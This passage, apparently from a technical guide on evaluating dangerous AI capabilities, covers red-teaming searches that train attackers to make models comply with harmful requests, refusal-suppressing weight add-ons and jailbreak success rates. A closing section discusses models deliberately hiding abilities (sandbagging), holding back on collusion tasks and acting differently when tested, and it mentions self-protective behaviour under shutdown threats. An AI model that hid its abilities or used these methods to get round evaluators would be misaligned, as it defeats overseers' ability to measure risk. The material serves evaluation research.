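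Their experiments give more practical evidence. Besides the learned controller, they tested one that imitated the recorded runs and one that forced a check before every submission. These are the changes in average mark, in percentage points, for five of the eight settings:

| Setting | Learned controller | Imitation | Forced check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service | +18.2 | +8.2 | +0.1 |
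| Database questions | +13.2 | +5.8 | −0.5 |
| Coding | +10.0 | −8.3 | 0.0 |
| Planning | +2.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 |
| Using several tools | −1.3 | −6.8 | +0.3 |

In the other three settings, the learned controller changed the mark by less than 1.5 points. Forcing a check barely helped in any setting, so a bonus for checking would have rewarded an action with little value of its own. After training, the controller checked before submitting in only 6% to 18% of runs, up from almost none.

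The marks come mostly from rubrics that give partial credit for qualities such as format and supporting evidence, so they are not rates of terminal success. The same scoring procedure produced both the training reward and the final result, so a controller that learned to exploit the rubric would have scored well on both. On coding, the revised scoring gave credit for testing and checking, so some of the 10-point gain may reflect more testing rather than better code. Each setting also had only 20 held-out tasks, which the agents repeated to give 180 runs.

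A separate measure of task success depended heavily on the threshold Yi and Song used to count a submission as premature. With one threshold, success on research questions fell by 2.6 points after training, and with another it rose by 9.6. They chose the first threshold because the second counted every run of the original agent as premature.

Learning from recorded runs also limits what the search can find. The controller can favour useful patterns that appear in those runs, but it can't directly learn a strategy that none of them contains. Evaluators who get a low score from such a search should check how varied the recorded runs were before they conclude that the model lacks the capability.

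## Comparing shaped and unshaped searches fairly

Many of the experiments described so far found that partial credit helps, but few changed only the partial credit. Zhao and colleagues, for example, also changed how each step of an attempt receives credit. To find out whether shaping made the difference, evaluators need to compare searches that differ only in the reward and repeat each one enough times to rule out luck. The comparison also helps them interpret a shaped search that finds nothing, because it shows how often that kind of search finds a capability that exists.

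### One criterion for every search

Evaluators should score every search by its terminal successes against the unmodified target. Milestones and successes against a weakened copy of the target don't count, even if they guided the search.

Each arm also needs the same number of tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a published comparison of two methods for getting a model to answer harmful requests. One method scored 89% and the other 31%. The original researchers had sampled 392 responses to each request for the first method and kept the most promising one, but sampled only one response for the second. A request that works on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392, so the gap is weak evidence about which method is better.

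Errors by the judge can also create a difference between arms. If r is the true success rate, the judge reports on average

(share of successes it passes) × r + (share of failures it passes) × (1 − r)

Suppose neither search ever succeeds. The unshaped search gets plain refusals, which are easy to judge, while the shaped search gets near misses. If the judge wrongly passes 2% of near misses and no refusals, the shaped search appears to succeed 2% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each method. This requires people to label a sample of responses from every method, including the one that seems to have failed.

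### Matching total compute

Compute alone can substantially change a measured capability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of cybersecurity tasks by how long they take a skilled human, and estimates the length at which the best models succeed 80% of the time. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased that estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. If a shaped search had 50 million tokens per attempt on that network and an unshaped one had 10 million, only the shaped search would have a realistic chance of success, whatever its reward.

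Evaluators can't correct for unequal budgets afterwards, because the effect of extra compute varies too much. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's results across seven benchmarks. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of difficult maths problems, but going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points on HealthBench, which tests medical answers. The effect also depends on the starting budget. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, the last step from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens added 1.3 points, whereas AISI gives a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the starting budget is 1 million. Newer models also gain more from extra compute than older ones, so a correction based on last year's models would soon be wrong.

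The budget has to include everything that an arm uses. McFadyen and colleagues leave the judge's tokens out of their counts, which makes sense when the same judge scores every model. Leaving them out would be unfair here, because a shaped search often gives the judge more work. If writing a prompt, answering it and judging the answer each take one unit of compute, an unshaped search uses three units per prompt. A search that also samples a weakened target and judges its response uses five, so the unshaped search can try 67% more prompts with the same compute. A token from a small searcher takes less compute than one from a large target, so evaluators should measure the budget in money or computing operations instead of tokens. They should also include the training of the weakened target.

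Evaluators can easily forget to account for tuning when they compare the two searches. If they try 17 versions of the shaped reward on a task before the final run, the shaped arm has had 18 chances to succeed and the unshaped arm only one. An unshaped search that succeeds in 10% of runs would have an 85% chance of succeeding at least once in 18 runs. The simplest solution is to give both arms the same tuning budget, use it on separate development tasks, and then freeze the settings.

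### Plotting sensitivity against budget

Comparing searches at a single budget can still mislead, since shaping may help early and make no difference later. Evaluators should therefore plot each search's sensitivity over a range of budgets. The estimate at each budget is the share of complete runs that have found a terminal success by that point. McFadyen and colleagues draw their curves in a similar way, crediting each attempt from the moment it first reaches its final score.

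Evaluators can get the whole curve from the same runs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, finds claims about budgets most credible when researchers take a completed run and work out what it would have achieved with a lower limit. This works for a search only if a run with the lower limit would have been identical up to that point. A bonus that fades to zero at the end of training breaks this condition, because a search with half the budget would have faded it twice as fast. Evaluators then need separate runs at each budget.

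If a curve is still rising at the largest budget, the search has not reached its limit. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining growth as

[y(T) − y(T/2)] / log₁₀ 2

where y is performance in percentage points and T is the largest budget. The result is in points per tenfold increase in compute, and they treat anything below 1 as weak growth. That threshold is too fine for a small set of searches. With ten runs, one extra success in the second half of the budget produces a value of 33. A flat curve from ten runs is also weak evidence of a plateau.

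### Control arms

An unshaped search with the same budget shows whether shaping helped, but not why. A full comparison has several more arms:

| Arm | Set-up | What its success would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped, larger budget | Terminal reward only, with several times the compute | Shaping saves compute but may not reach anything new |
| Scrambled progress | Real terminal reward, with progress scores shuffled among attempts | The gain doesn't depend on information about progress |
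| Positive control | Both searches on a model known to have the skill | The search can find the skill when it is there |
| Negative control | Both searches on a model known to lack the skill | The judge is wrong, or the search taught or supplied the skill |

The larger unshaped arm should include plain repeated sampling, which can be strong. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, using a setting that made its responses highly varied, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study reached 88%, although that study used a different judge. Many of the requests were harmless, which would make both figures too high as measures of misuse.

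The scrambled arm is needed because training with random rewards sometimes improves a model considerably. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic reward checks, describes a result in which random rewards raised one Qwen model's mathematics score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards did little or nothing for Llama and OLMo models in the same work, so evaluators need to run this control on the model they are using.

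*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such results can vary. They trained a version of OLMo 2 on arithmetic problems, using stored answers and rewards that carried no information about which answers were correct. Accuracy rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in the best of 16 runs, but the average gain was 4.5 points. Evaluators who ran this control once could conclude either that random rewards do nothing or that they work extremely well.

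The starting model also mattered. An earlier version of OLMo 2, trained on the same answers and rewards, gained 0.6 points on average and never finished above 9.5%. Mao and colleagues suggest that random updates can make an ability easier to use if the model already largely has it. They trained the model under test, so the effect could be smaller when training changes only a searcher that writes prompts.

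To scramble a progress signal, evaluators can shuffle the progress scores within each group of attempts and leave the terminal rewards unchanged. The scores stay equally varied but no longer indicate which attempts came closer to success. If the scrambled arm does as well as the shaped one, the milestones have added nothing.

A positive control has to test a skill that the model rarely shows. If the model shows the skill in half its attempts, both searches will find it, and evaluators will learn nothing about how well each search finds rare successes. Evaluators can make an ability rare by using a password-locked model and choosing a suitable lock. Before testing the shaped search on the locked model, they should check that the unshaped search usually fails on it.

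Confirming that a model lacks a skill is harder. A much weaker model is the obvious negative control, but evaluators can also make the task impossible. In the earlier example, where a model has to convert a file of sensor readings, they could delete the file and keep the same checks. Any terminal success would then come from a fault in the checks or a leak of the answer. Deleting the file doesn't test whether training has taught the model to convert the format, so evaluators who fine-tune the target still need a weaker model.

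### Choosing tasks before seeing results

Evaluators naturally want to test shaping on tasks where an unshaped search has failed, but reusing those failures as the baseline can bias the comparison. Suppose shaping has no effect and either search succeeds in 30% of runs on every task. An unshaped pilot on 20 tasks fails on about 14. A shaped search on those 14 then succeeds on about four, as would a new unshaped run. Comparing the shaped search with the pilot would wrongly suggest an improvement from zero to four.

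*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem, known as circular analysis, in AISI's research on unsanctioned behaviour by language models. The first test scenarios typically produced no such behaviour, so the researchers had to revise them until some appeared. When revision stops at a version that happens to produce the behaviour, almost any further change will probably make the behaviour rarer. If researchers removed a shutdown threat from a scenario revised this way and the behaviour became less common, they might conclude without good evidence that the model had been protecting itself.

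Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this bias by testing each revision on randomly chosen versions of the scenario and on randomly chosen models. They also registered their research questions and analysis in advance. Evaluators of shaped searches can do the same by developing milestones on a random sample of tasks and models. Before the main runs, they should write down the tasks, budgets, success criterion, number of runs and statistical test. If they choose tasks on which a pilot failed, they should say so and run every arm again from the start.

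These precautions make a comparison fairer but don't make the tasks representative. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they had still optimised their scenarios to produce bad behaviour. Similarly, a shaped search that outperforms an unshaped one on tasks chosen for their difficulty may have no advantage on ordinary tasks.

### Repeating whole searches

At the end of a search, evaluators can draw many samples from the trained searcher. If 256 samples contain no success, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is the value of p for which

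(1 − p)^256 = 0.05

which is about 1.2%. The common formula of the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from 0% to 0% here, so evaluators should use the exact calculation.

The bound applies only to that trained searcher. Another run of the same search could produce a very different searcher, because training depends on which prompts and responses it samples. To learn about the search itself, evaluators have to treat each complete run as one observation. If three runs all fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a new run succeeds is 63%, however many samples evaluators drew from each run. Ten failed runs lower the bound to 26%, and 29 lower it to just under 10%.

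Comparing two searches requires repeated runs, and three runs per arm are too few to reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05 in a two-sided exact test. The clearest possible result is that all three shaped runs succeed and all three unshaped runs fail. There are 20 ways to distribute three successes among six runs, and two of these put all the successes in one arm, so p = 2/20 = 0.10. Comparing the runs' success rates with a rank test doesn't help, because the smallest possible p-value is also 0.10.

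| Shaped runs that succeed | Unshaped runs that succeed | Two-sided exact p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.10 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.03 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.14 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.048 |
| 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0.08 |

Four runs per arm are enough only if the arms separate perfectly, so a single lucky unshaped run would make the sample too small. Eight or ten runs per arm would be better where resources allow. Evaluators also have to decide in advance what counts as a successful run. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if the model succeeds in at least two independent attempts, which excludes some lucky successes. A similar rule for searches would require at least two terminal successes in fresh samples from the final searcher.

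The p-value doesn't show how large the difference is, so evaluators should also report an interval. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend Bayesian regression models with 95% intervals, and they measure effects as odds ratios. Raising the success rate from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds of success by 5.2, but the same four-point increase from 50% multiplies them by only 1.2. For searches, the model should include a term for each run, so that 256 samples from one searcher don't count as 256 separate searches. When one arm has no successes, the interval depends heavily on the prior, so evaluators should show the result under more than one prior.

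### Curriculum of Models as a test case

Burzyński and colleagues provide a useful case because they compared three searches and reported the variation between runs. Their method, Curriculum of Models, changes the target's difficulty and leaves the reward as the judge's score. They fine-tuned a small add-on to the target's weights that suppresses refusals. With the add-on at full strength, the target rarely refuses. They then reduced its strength to zero in five equal steps, leaving the original target.

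The searcher begins with the weakest target and writes 64 prompts per update. When the average score for a group of prompts reaches 60 out of 100, it moves on to the next target. Scores fall after each move and then recover if training goes well. Once the searcher reaches the original target, it stays there for the rest of its 400 updates.

The steps in a curriculum have to be small enough. On one behaviour used for tuning, all three runs with a two-step curriculum reached the original target but failed there. Five and ten steps both worked. Moving on too early also caused trouble. When the average required to move on was 20, one of the three runs got stuck before reaching the original target.

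For the main comparison, Burzyński and colleagues trained a separate searcher for each behaviour, with three runs per method. They drew 256 prompts from each final searcher, sent each prompt once to the original target, and counted only responses that met every criterion. Each cell below lists the average success rates for four behaviours, in the same order across a row:

| Target | Direct training | PRBO | Curriculum |
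|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning off | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0%, 10% | 0.4%, 11%, 1%, 50% |
| Gemma 4 31B, reasoning on | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 11%, 0.3%, 5%, 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0%, 0%, 16%, 0% | 0.1%, 0%, 0%, 0.1% | 26%, 61%, 59%, 33% |

The curriculum had the highest average success rate in all twelve settings, but some of its leads were tiny. The averages of 0.3% and 0.4% correspond to two and three successes in 768 samples, and the published figures imply that in each case all the successes came from a single run. Success rates also varied widely between runs in the same setting, for example from 0% to 26% where the average was 11%.

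With three runs per method, no single setting can give a p-value below 0.10. The consistency across settings is much stronger evidence. The curriculum beat direct training in all eight combinations of behaviour and target, counting Gemma's two modes together. If the methods were equally good and the combinations independent, one method would win all eight less than 1% of the time.

That calculation applies to behaviours like those Burzyński and colleagues selected, which a weakened target showed readily but no pilot prompt had drawn from the original. The pilot prompts came from a searcher they had fine-tuned to stop refusing, and direct training started from that same searcher, so the direct arm was almost certain to start without a reward signal on these tasks. This is a sensible way to study sparse rewards, but it can't show how often the curriculum would help on tasks not selected this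 way.

In another experiment, they ran all three methods against gpt-oss-120b on the four behaviours they had selected for Gemma. Direct training narrowly beat the curriculum on three of them, with success rates of 86%, 89% and 91% compared with 81%, 88% and 88%. On the fourth, direct training scored 0% and the curriculum 71%. Direct training seems to do as well as the curriculum once it gets started, and the curriculum's main advantage is that it gets started more often.

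The comparison is complicated because the arms differed in both the starting searcher and the training method. Only the direct arm's searcher was fine-tuned against refusals, which cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 92% to 2%. This was meant to strengthen the baseline, and the curriculum outperformed that baseline without the fine-tuning. The difference may have mattered most for PRBO, because the searcher never learned to stop refusing in 40 of its 48 single-behaviour runs. Burzyński and colleagues tried PRBO with the fine-tuned searcher on only one behaviour. Running every method from both starting points would make the comparison cleaner.

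Equal numbers of updates don't guarantee equal compute. In 400 updates, each search writes 25,600 prompts, but the final version of PRBO samples two responses to each prompt while the other methods sample one. PRBO was also tried with 17 settings on the tuning behaviour, and a fair comparison would include the compute used to tune every method. A single-behaviour run cost about $50, so ten runs of each method on one behaviour would cost about $1,500.

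The judge is another source of doubt, because the same model supplied both the training reward and the final verdict. Five other judge models agreed with its pass-or-fail verdicts on 78% to 90% of a sample. All five were stricter on responses from gpt-oss-120b, which was also the main judge. The sample came only from the curriculum's searchers, so it can't show whether the judge made more mistakes on one method than another. Burzyński and colleagues also dropped a behaviour that even the weakened Gemma hadn't produced. It could have served as a negative control, because a high success rate there would have suggested a problem with the judge.

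The order of the methods changed when each searcher trained on eight behaviours at once. These are the average success rates on the 39 held-out behaviours:

| Target | Direct training | PRBO | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.0% | 60.0% | 44.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56.4% | 62.8% | 54.3% |

PRBO now came first on both targets, and direct training slightly outperformed the curriculum on gpt-oss-120b. Each method still had only three runs. Testing on 39 behaviours measures each searcher more broadly but adds no new searches, so the small differences on gpt-oss-120b could easily be luck.

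The mixture may have acted as a curriculum, with the easier behaviours learned first and less need for other shaping as a result. This fits the results on gpt-oss-120b, where direct training did well with the mixture but failed on three of the four hard behaviours it trained on alone. It is less convincing for Gemma, where direct training mostly failed even with the mixture. An evaluator with one hard task should therefore add an unshaped arm that trains on that task together with easier, related ones, which requires neither milestones nor a weakened target.

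## Estimating a success rate from partial progress

A success rate measured after a shaped search applies to the target model combined with whatever the search found. If a searcher finds a prompt on which the model succeeds 20% of the time, the same model might succeed only once in 100,000 attempts with the original prompt. An evaluator worried about a determined attacker needs the 20% rate, because an attacker can search too. For ordinary use, the relevant rate is the much lower one, which the search doesn't measure and which is too low to estimate by counting successes.

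Evaluators can also use partial progress, without rewarding it, to estimate the lower rate. They can split one tiny probability into several larger ones, measure those and multiply them.

### Multiplying milestone rates

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method of this kind in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). When a model never completed a task from start to finish, they placed it in a prepared state at the start of each milestone, as if it had already passed the earlier ones, and ran it ten times from there. The estimated success rate is

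P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of passing the second milestone after passing the first. The formula assumes that the model can succeed only by passing every milestone in order.

Suppose a task has four milestones with success rates of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Their product gives an estimated overall success rate of 1.2%. With 100 runs per milestone, the standard error is about 0.36 percentage points, compared with 1.09 points for 100 complete runs. This comparison is a little unfair, because the milestone method makes 400 attempts at single stages. A complete run gets through 1.76 stages on average before it fails or finishes, so 400 stage attempts would be enough for about 227 complete runs if every stage uses the same resources. The milestone estimate would still have only about a quarter of the variance of an estimate from those 227 runs.

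Now suppose the model can also finish by a route that skips the milestones, which adds 5 percentage points to its success rate. The true rate is 6.2%, but the milestone estimate stays at 1.2%, and more milestone data would make it more precise without correcting it. A hundred complete runs would have a 99.8% chance of producing at least one success, so evaluators should make some complete runs even when they expect them all to fail.

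Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested how much this matters. They chose ten tasks in which each step depended on the last, such as following a trail of puzzles through text files. For each task, they ran GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 100 times on the whole task and 100 times on each milestone. Each later milestone started from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous one.

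They graded the complete runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the correct value at every milestone in order, as the formula assumes. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted. The strict rate fell outside the 97.5% interval around the milestone estimate on one task. The outcome rate fell outside it on seven of the ten, and the milestone estimate was too low every time. Five of the tasks show the range, along with estimates from a second method:

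| Task | Strict grading | Outcome grading | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a program twice | 1% | 3% | 0.1% (0.3%) | 0.8% |
| Collatz sequence | 72% | 76% | 66.6% (75.3%) | 13.8% |
| Puzzle trail | 46% | 79% | 39.2% (47.7%) | 0.4% |
| Freon volume | 58% | 91% | 55.6% (64.9%) | 0.2% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 96% | 95.2% (96.6%) | 0.4% |

Some of the seven misses are small. On the Collatz task, the outcome rate exceeded the upper limit by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The gaps on the puzzle trail and the freon task are far too large to be chance. Agents often reached the right answer without submitting every intermediate value correctly and in order, even though the tasks suited the method.

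The experiment provides little evidence about rare successes, which are the reason for using the method. Only one task had a success rate below 20%. Its strict rate of 1% comes from a single success, so it doesn't clearly conflict with the estimate of 0.1%. However, the three successes under outcome grading suggest that the estimate was too low.

### Why expert best-of-N gives low estimates

Phuong and colleagues had a further method for milestones that a model never passed. At each step, the model writes N possible next actions, and the evaluators sort them from most to least probable. A human expert then picks the first one that would make progress. If it is the i-th on the list, the step counts as having probability

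1/(i(i + 1))

and the estimate for the task is the product over all steps. The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, so they can serve as a prior over where the useful action will appear. Taking −log₂ of a weight gives the number of bits of help that the expert is supposed to have provided.

Since i is at least 1, the weight is at most 1/(1 × 2), or one half. The method therefore at least halves the estimate at every step, even one the model always gets right, which should have a weight of 1. In the doubling task, the agent submits a number, doubles it and submits the result, through eight milestones. It succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert estimate was 0.4%, which is what eight first choices would give (1/2⁸ = 0.39%).

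Højmark and colleagues argue that no formula can convert expert bits into a success rate. If evaluators add trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing a greeting, each step adds one bit but barely changes the true success rate. With enough of these steps, the easy task has as many bits as a hard one.

Very hard steps can instead make the estimate too high. In the experiment, the expert chose from 16 completions per step, and the average excluded failed runs. If a useful action appears once in 1,000 completions, about 1.6% of sets of 16 will contain one. In those sets, the step gets a weight of at least 1/272, well above 1/1,000. Excluding failures raises the estimates, yet the highest for any task was only 13.8%. Evaluators can use the method to learn what kind of help a model needs, but they shouldn't report its product as a probability.

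### What a record of failures certifies

On dangerous tasks, a model may fail every run at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues found this on "Implement paper", a task with four milestones, where two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. They reported an upper bound below 1 in 2,700 on the chance that one complete trial succeeds.

Someone who wants to misuse a model will usually try more than once. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, calculate how many attempts the same forty failures can cover if the chance of completing the task must stay below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. One attempt here means one try at one milestone. The answer depends mainly on what the agent loses when it fails:

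| After a failed attempt | Attempts covered |
|---|---|
| The agent loses all progress (bound from a formula) | 169 |
| The agent loses all progress (computer-assisted bound) | 185 |
| The agent keeps the milestones it has passed | 10 |

The calculation starts with the highest success rate that is plausible after forty failures. If every milestone has success rate p, the chance of forty failures is (1 − p)^40, which falls to 2.5% when p is about 8.8%. Rates can differ between milestones, but equal rates give the largest product consistent with the record.

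If a failure erases all progress, the agent needs four successes in a row, which have a probability of 0.088⁴, or about 0.00006. In B attempts, a run of four can end in B − 3 places, so the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3) × 0.00006. This bound stays below 1% up to B = 169. It does not account for the attempts the agent uses on failed starts, and a computer search that does raises the limit to 185.

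If the agent keeps its progress, the four successes don't have to be consecutive. At a success rate of 8.8%, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven. The difference between keeping and losing progress grows with the number of attempts. To cover a million attempts at a four-milestone task with a target risk of 0.01%, evaluators would need about 1,200 failures if progress is lost and 16 million if it is kept. An attacker who can reuse a working account or a saved file from an earlier attempt is keeping progress, so evaluators shouldn't assume a full reset without checking the task.

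Many tasks fall between the two extremes because only some milestones save progress. If the agent will almost certainly get through a stretch within its budget, testing that stretch adds almost nothing to the certificate. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that when budgets are large and risks are rare, the best plan spreads the tests evenly over the milestones in the other stretches.

These limits depend on assumptions about both the test and the model's later use. In the test, each milestone must have a fixed success rate, and evaluators must choose the number of runs in advance. In later use, the agent must pass the milestones in order, with no shortcuts, and every try must count against the budget. Whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone must be no higher than in the test.

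Failures in attempts that start from prepared states can't show whether the conditions on later use hold. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call these conditions the transport assumption and state that the audit does not test it. The assumption can fail even if average success rates are the same in both settings. Suppose a hidden cause, such as whether a machine has a particular tool installed, makes every attempt succeed in 9% of campaigns and fail in the rest. Tests on fresh machines would find a 9% success rate at each of two milestones. If progress is kept, the formula gives a 0.81% chance of completing both in two attempts, but the true chance is 9%.

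### Continuing promising runs and correcting for it

Multilevel splitting, a family of methods from rare-event statistics, focuses on promising runs without assuming that only those runs can succeed. In the version described in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026), evaluators set a series of thresholds on a score that measures progress. They save the complete state of the simulation whenever a run reaches a threshold, start new runs from the saved states, and multiply the shares of runs that reach each successive threshold to estimate the success rate. Højmark and colleagues' milestone runs worked in much the same way, with milestones as thresholds.

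Weighted ensemble sampling keeps the less promising runs as well. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) applies it to text generation, where a run is a partly written response. The procedure also fits the four-milestone task. Suppose evaluators start 100 runs, each with a weight of 0.01. When they pause after a while, 20 runs have passed the first two milestones and 80 have not. The 20 have a combined weight of 0.20, and the 80 have 0.80.

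The evaluators want to see more of the promising group, so they draw 50 runs from it at random, with repeats, and give each copy a weight of 0.20/50 = 0.004. They draw another 50 from the other group, each with a weight of 0.80/50 = 0.016. All 100 then continue to the end. About 6% of the promising runs pass the last two milestones (0.3 × 0.2), which gives three successes. About 6% of the others finish by the route that skips the milestones, which gives another three. The estimate is

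3 × 0.004 + 3 × 0.016 = 0.06

or 6%, close to the true rate of 6.2%. The milestone method would have abandoned the 80 runs and reported 1.2%.

The weights correct for the extra copies. Consider a run with weight w in a group with total weight W, from which evaluators draw n copies in proportion to weight. They will draw that run n × w/W times on average, and each copy has weight W/n, so the combined weight of the run's copies averages w. Liu, Didier and colleagues prove that the final estimate is therefore unbiased for any progress score and any way of grouping the runs. This requires that the model continue exactly as it normally would between pauses, that every group containing a run keep at least one, and that the criterion for success be fixed.

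An unbiased estimate can still be too low most of the time. If the evaluators had kept only 5 runs from the less promising group, each would have a weight of 0.16. About 72% of the time, none of the five would succeed and the estimate would be near 1.2%. In most of the remaining cases it would be about 17%. The average would still be 6.2%, but an evaluator who ran the procedure once would probably report a number far below it. Copies of the same run share its early history, so they provide less information than the same number of separate runs. The safest way to measure the uncertainty is to repeat the whole procedure several times.

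For an agent task, evaluators must also be able to copy the entire environment, including files, running programs and the model's context. That is practical in a closed simulation but difficult on a live website.

### Subset simulation, step by step

Splitting restarts runs partway through. Subset simulation can instead work with whole inputs, which suits the question of how often prompts of a certain kind trigger a behaviour. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), one such behaviour is writing a response of at least 20,000 tokens, which can waste a lot of compute. The method works as follows:

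1. Draw 1,000 prompts from a fixed distribution and score each by the length of the response.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest responses and set a threshold at the shortest of these. About 10% of prompts from the distribution exceed it.
3. Make small random changes to the kept prompts, accepting a change only if the new response also reaches the threshold. An acceptance rule makes the new prompts follow the original distribution, restricted to those above the threshold. Continue until there are 1,000 prompts again.
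4. Repeat with higher thresholds until the next one would reach the target length.
5. Multiply 0.1 for each completed threshold by the share of the final set that reaches the target.

For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a third of the final set reached 20,000, so the estimate was

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

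or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 evaluations. Plain sampling with the same budget would have found about one such response, too few for a useful estimate.

Eshra and colleagues compared the method with direct sampling in four settings on open-weight models. In each setting, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities they compared, and warn that tied scores can introduce bias. Milestone counts would produce many ties. If 30% of attempts have passed exactly two milestones and none has passed more, no threshold can separate the best 10%.

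The estimate also depends heavily on which prompts evaluators sample. Eshra and colleagues turned random numbers into short prompts using a second model's vocabulary. Sonnet's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts. When they changed the second model, the estimate for one of Nvidia's Nemotron models fell from 54.5% to 0.9%. They present these numbers as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as rates in ordinary use. *SCARCE* (2026) uses subset simulation to estimate the probability of a jailbreak across a population of users, which is closer to deployment, but its estimate also depends on stated assumptions about who those users are.

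The guarantee that the estimate is unbiased can also weaken when evaluators sample something more convenient than prompts. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used adaptive multilevel splitting, a close relative of subset simulation, to estimate how often small language models would produce particular tokens, with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. They searched over the models' internal activations, which meant fitting an approximate distribution to them. Unlike the ideal version of the method, theirs is unbiased only as far as that approximation is correct.

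When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, their method beat the strongest earlier one on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. For evaluators of dangerous capabilities, underestimates are usually worse, so an unbiased method won't always be the best choice.

### What a progress score has to know

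These methods save effort only if the score separates runs that are likely to succeed from runs that are not. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a yes-or-no verdict on the finished run is useless for this purpose. The score has to be informative about unfinished runs and failed ones.

The ideal score is the probability that a run will eventually succeed, given everything that has happened so far. Before the model has done anything, that probability is the success rate evaluators are trying to estimate, so they can't compute the ideal score without solving the original problem. Training a model to predict this probability is also hard, because a behaviour that appears once in a million runs provides about one positive example per million.

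Evaluators therefore have to use an approximation, such as milestones written by someone who knows the task. Liu, Didier and colleagues derive their approximation from the target model's internal representations, which can indicate early in a response whether it will be unsafe. They report that this made estimates more efficient and reliable on several safety-related tasks, including one on toxic stories.

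Even a good score may not lead the search to every kind of success. Yang and colleagues tested an earlier method that makes small changes to existing responses and uses a score to decide which to keep. That method found no examples of events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000, apparently because small changes seldom lead from one isolated group of successes to another. Their own method, which uses importance weighting with a modified copy of the model, found events as rare as 1 in a billion. An estimate of zero from a splitting method may therefore mean only that the search never reached a region containing successes.

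### When a failed search bounds the risk

Evaluators often want to conclude from a failed search that the model won't do better after release. Redwood Research breaks this inference into premises that evaluators can check one at a time.

The argument is simplest when the danger comes from people who might prompt or fine-tune the model. Evaluators then have to show that their own team is at least as capable as those people. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber and outperform the lone terrorists likely to attempt the same thing. Evaluators have to repeat the comparison as prompting and training methods improve. If the weights are public, no team can match everyone who will ever work on them.

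The other danger is that the model performs worse in the test than it would in use. Evaluators first need a reasonably complete list of ways this could happen. A model might deliberately hide an ability, avoid a task because it seems harmful, or imitate a typical human's performance when it could do better.

They then need to show that these behaviours would appear during training, so that training can correct them. This requires that a model that underperforms on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks. Assigning tasks at random helps only when there are enough tasks. With ten dangerous tasks split into two groups of five, a model that holds back only on collusion with other models will show nothing unusual in training if that task is in the test group.

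The reward must also penalize underperformance, but a poor judge or mediocre demonstrations can keep it from doing so, as with the password-locked models. Even expert demonstrations may be worse than what the model could do in its own way. On one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to copy the humans could make them worse. A milestone reward also gives no training signal for reaching the last milestone if every attempt stops at the one before it.

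Even a good reward helps only if training on it changes the model's behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model may avoid the attempts that training would reinforce, so Redwood Research suggests having people propose strategies and check whether the model carries them out competently. Supervised training can instead fail because there are too few demonstrations, or because the model recognises text it didn't write and behaves differently when it writes its own.

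Finally, evaluators have to connect the test to the harm they are worried about. They usually measure a substitute task, and a low score on it puts an upper bound on the risk only if the real task is at least as hard for the model.

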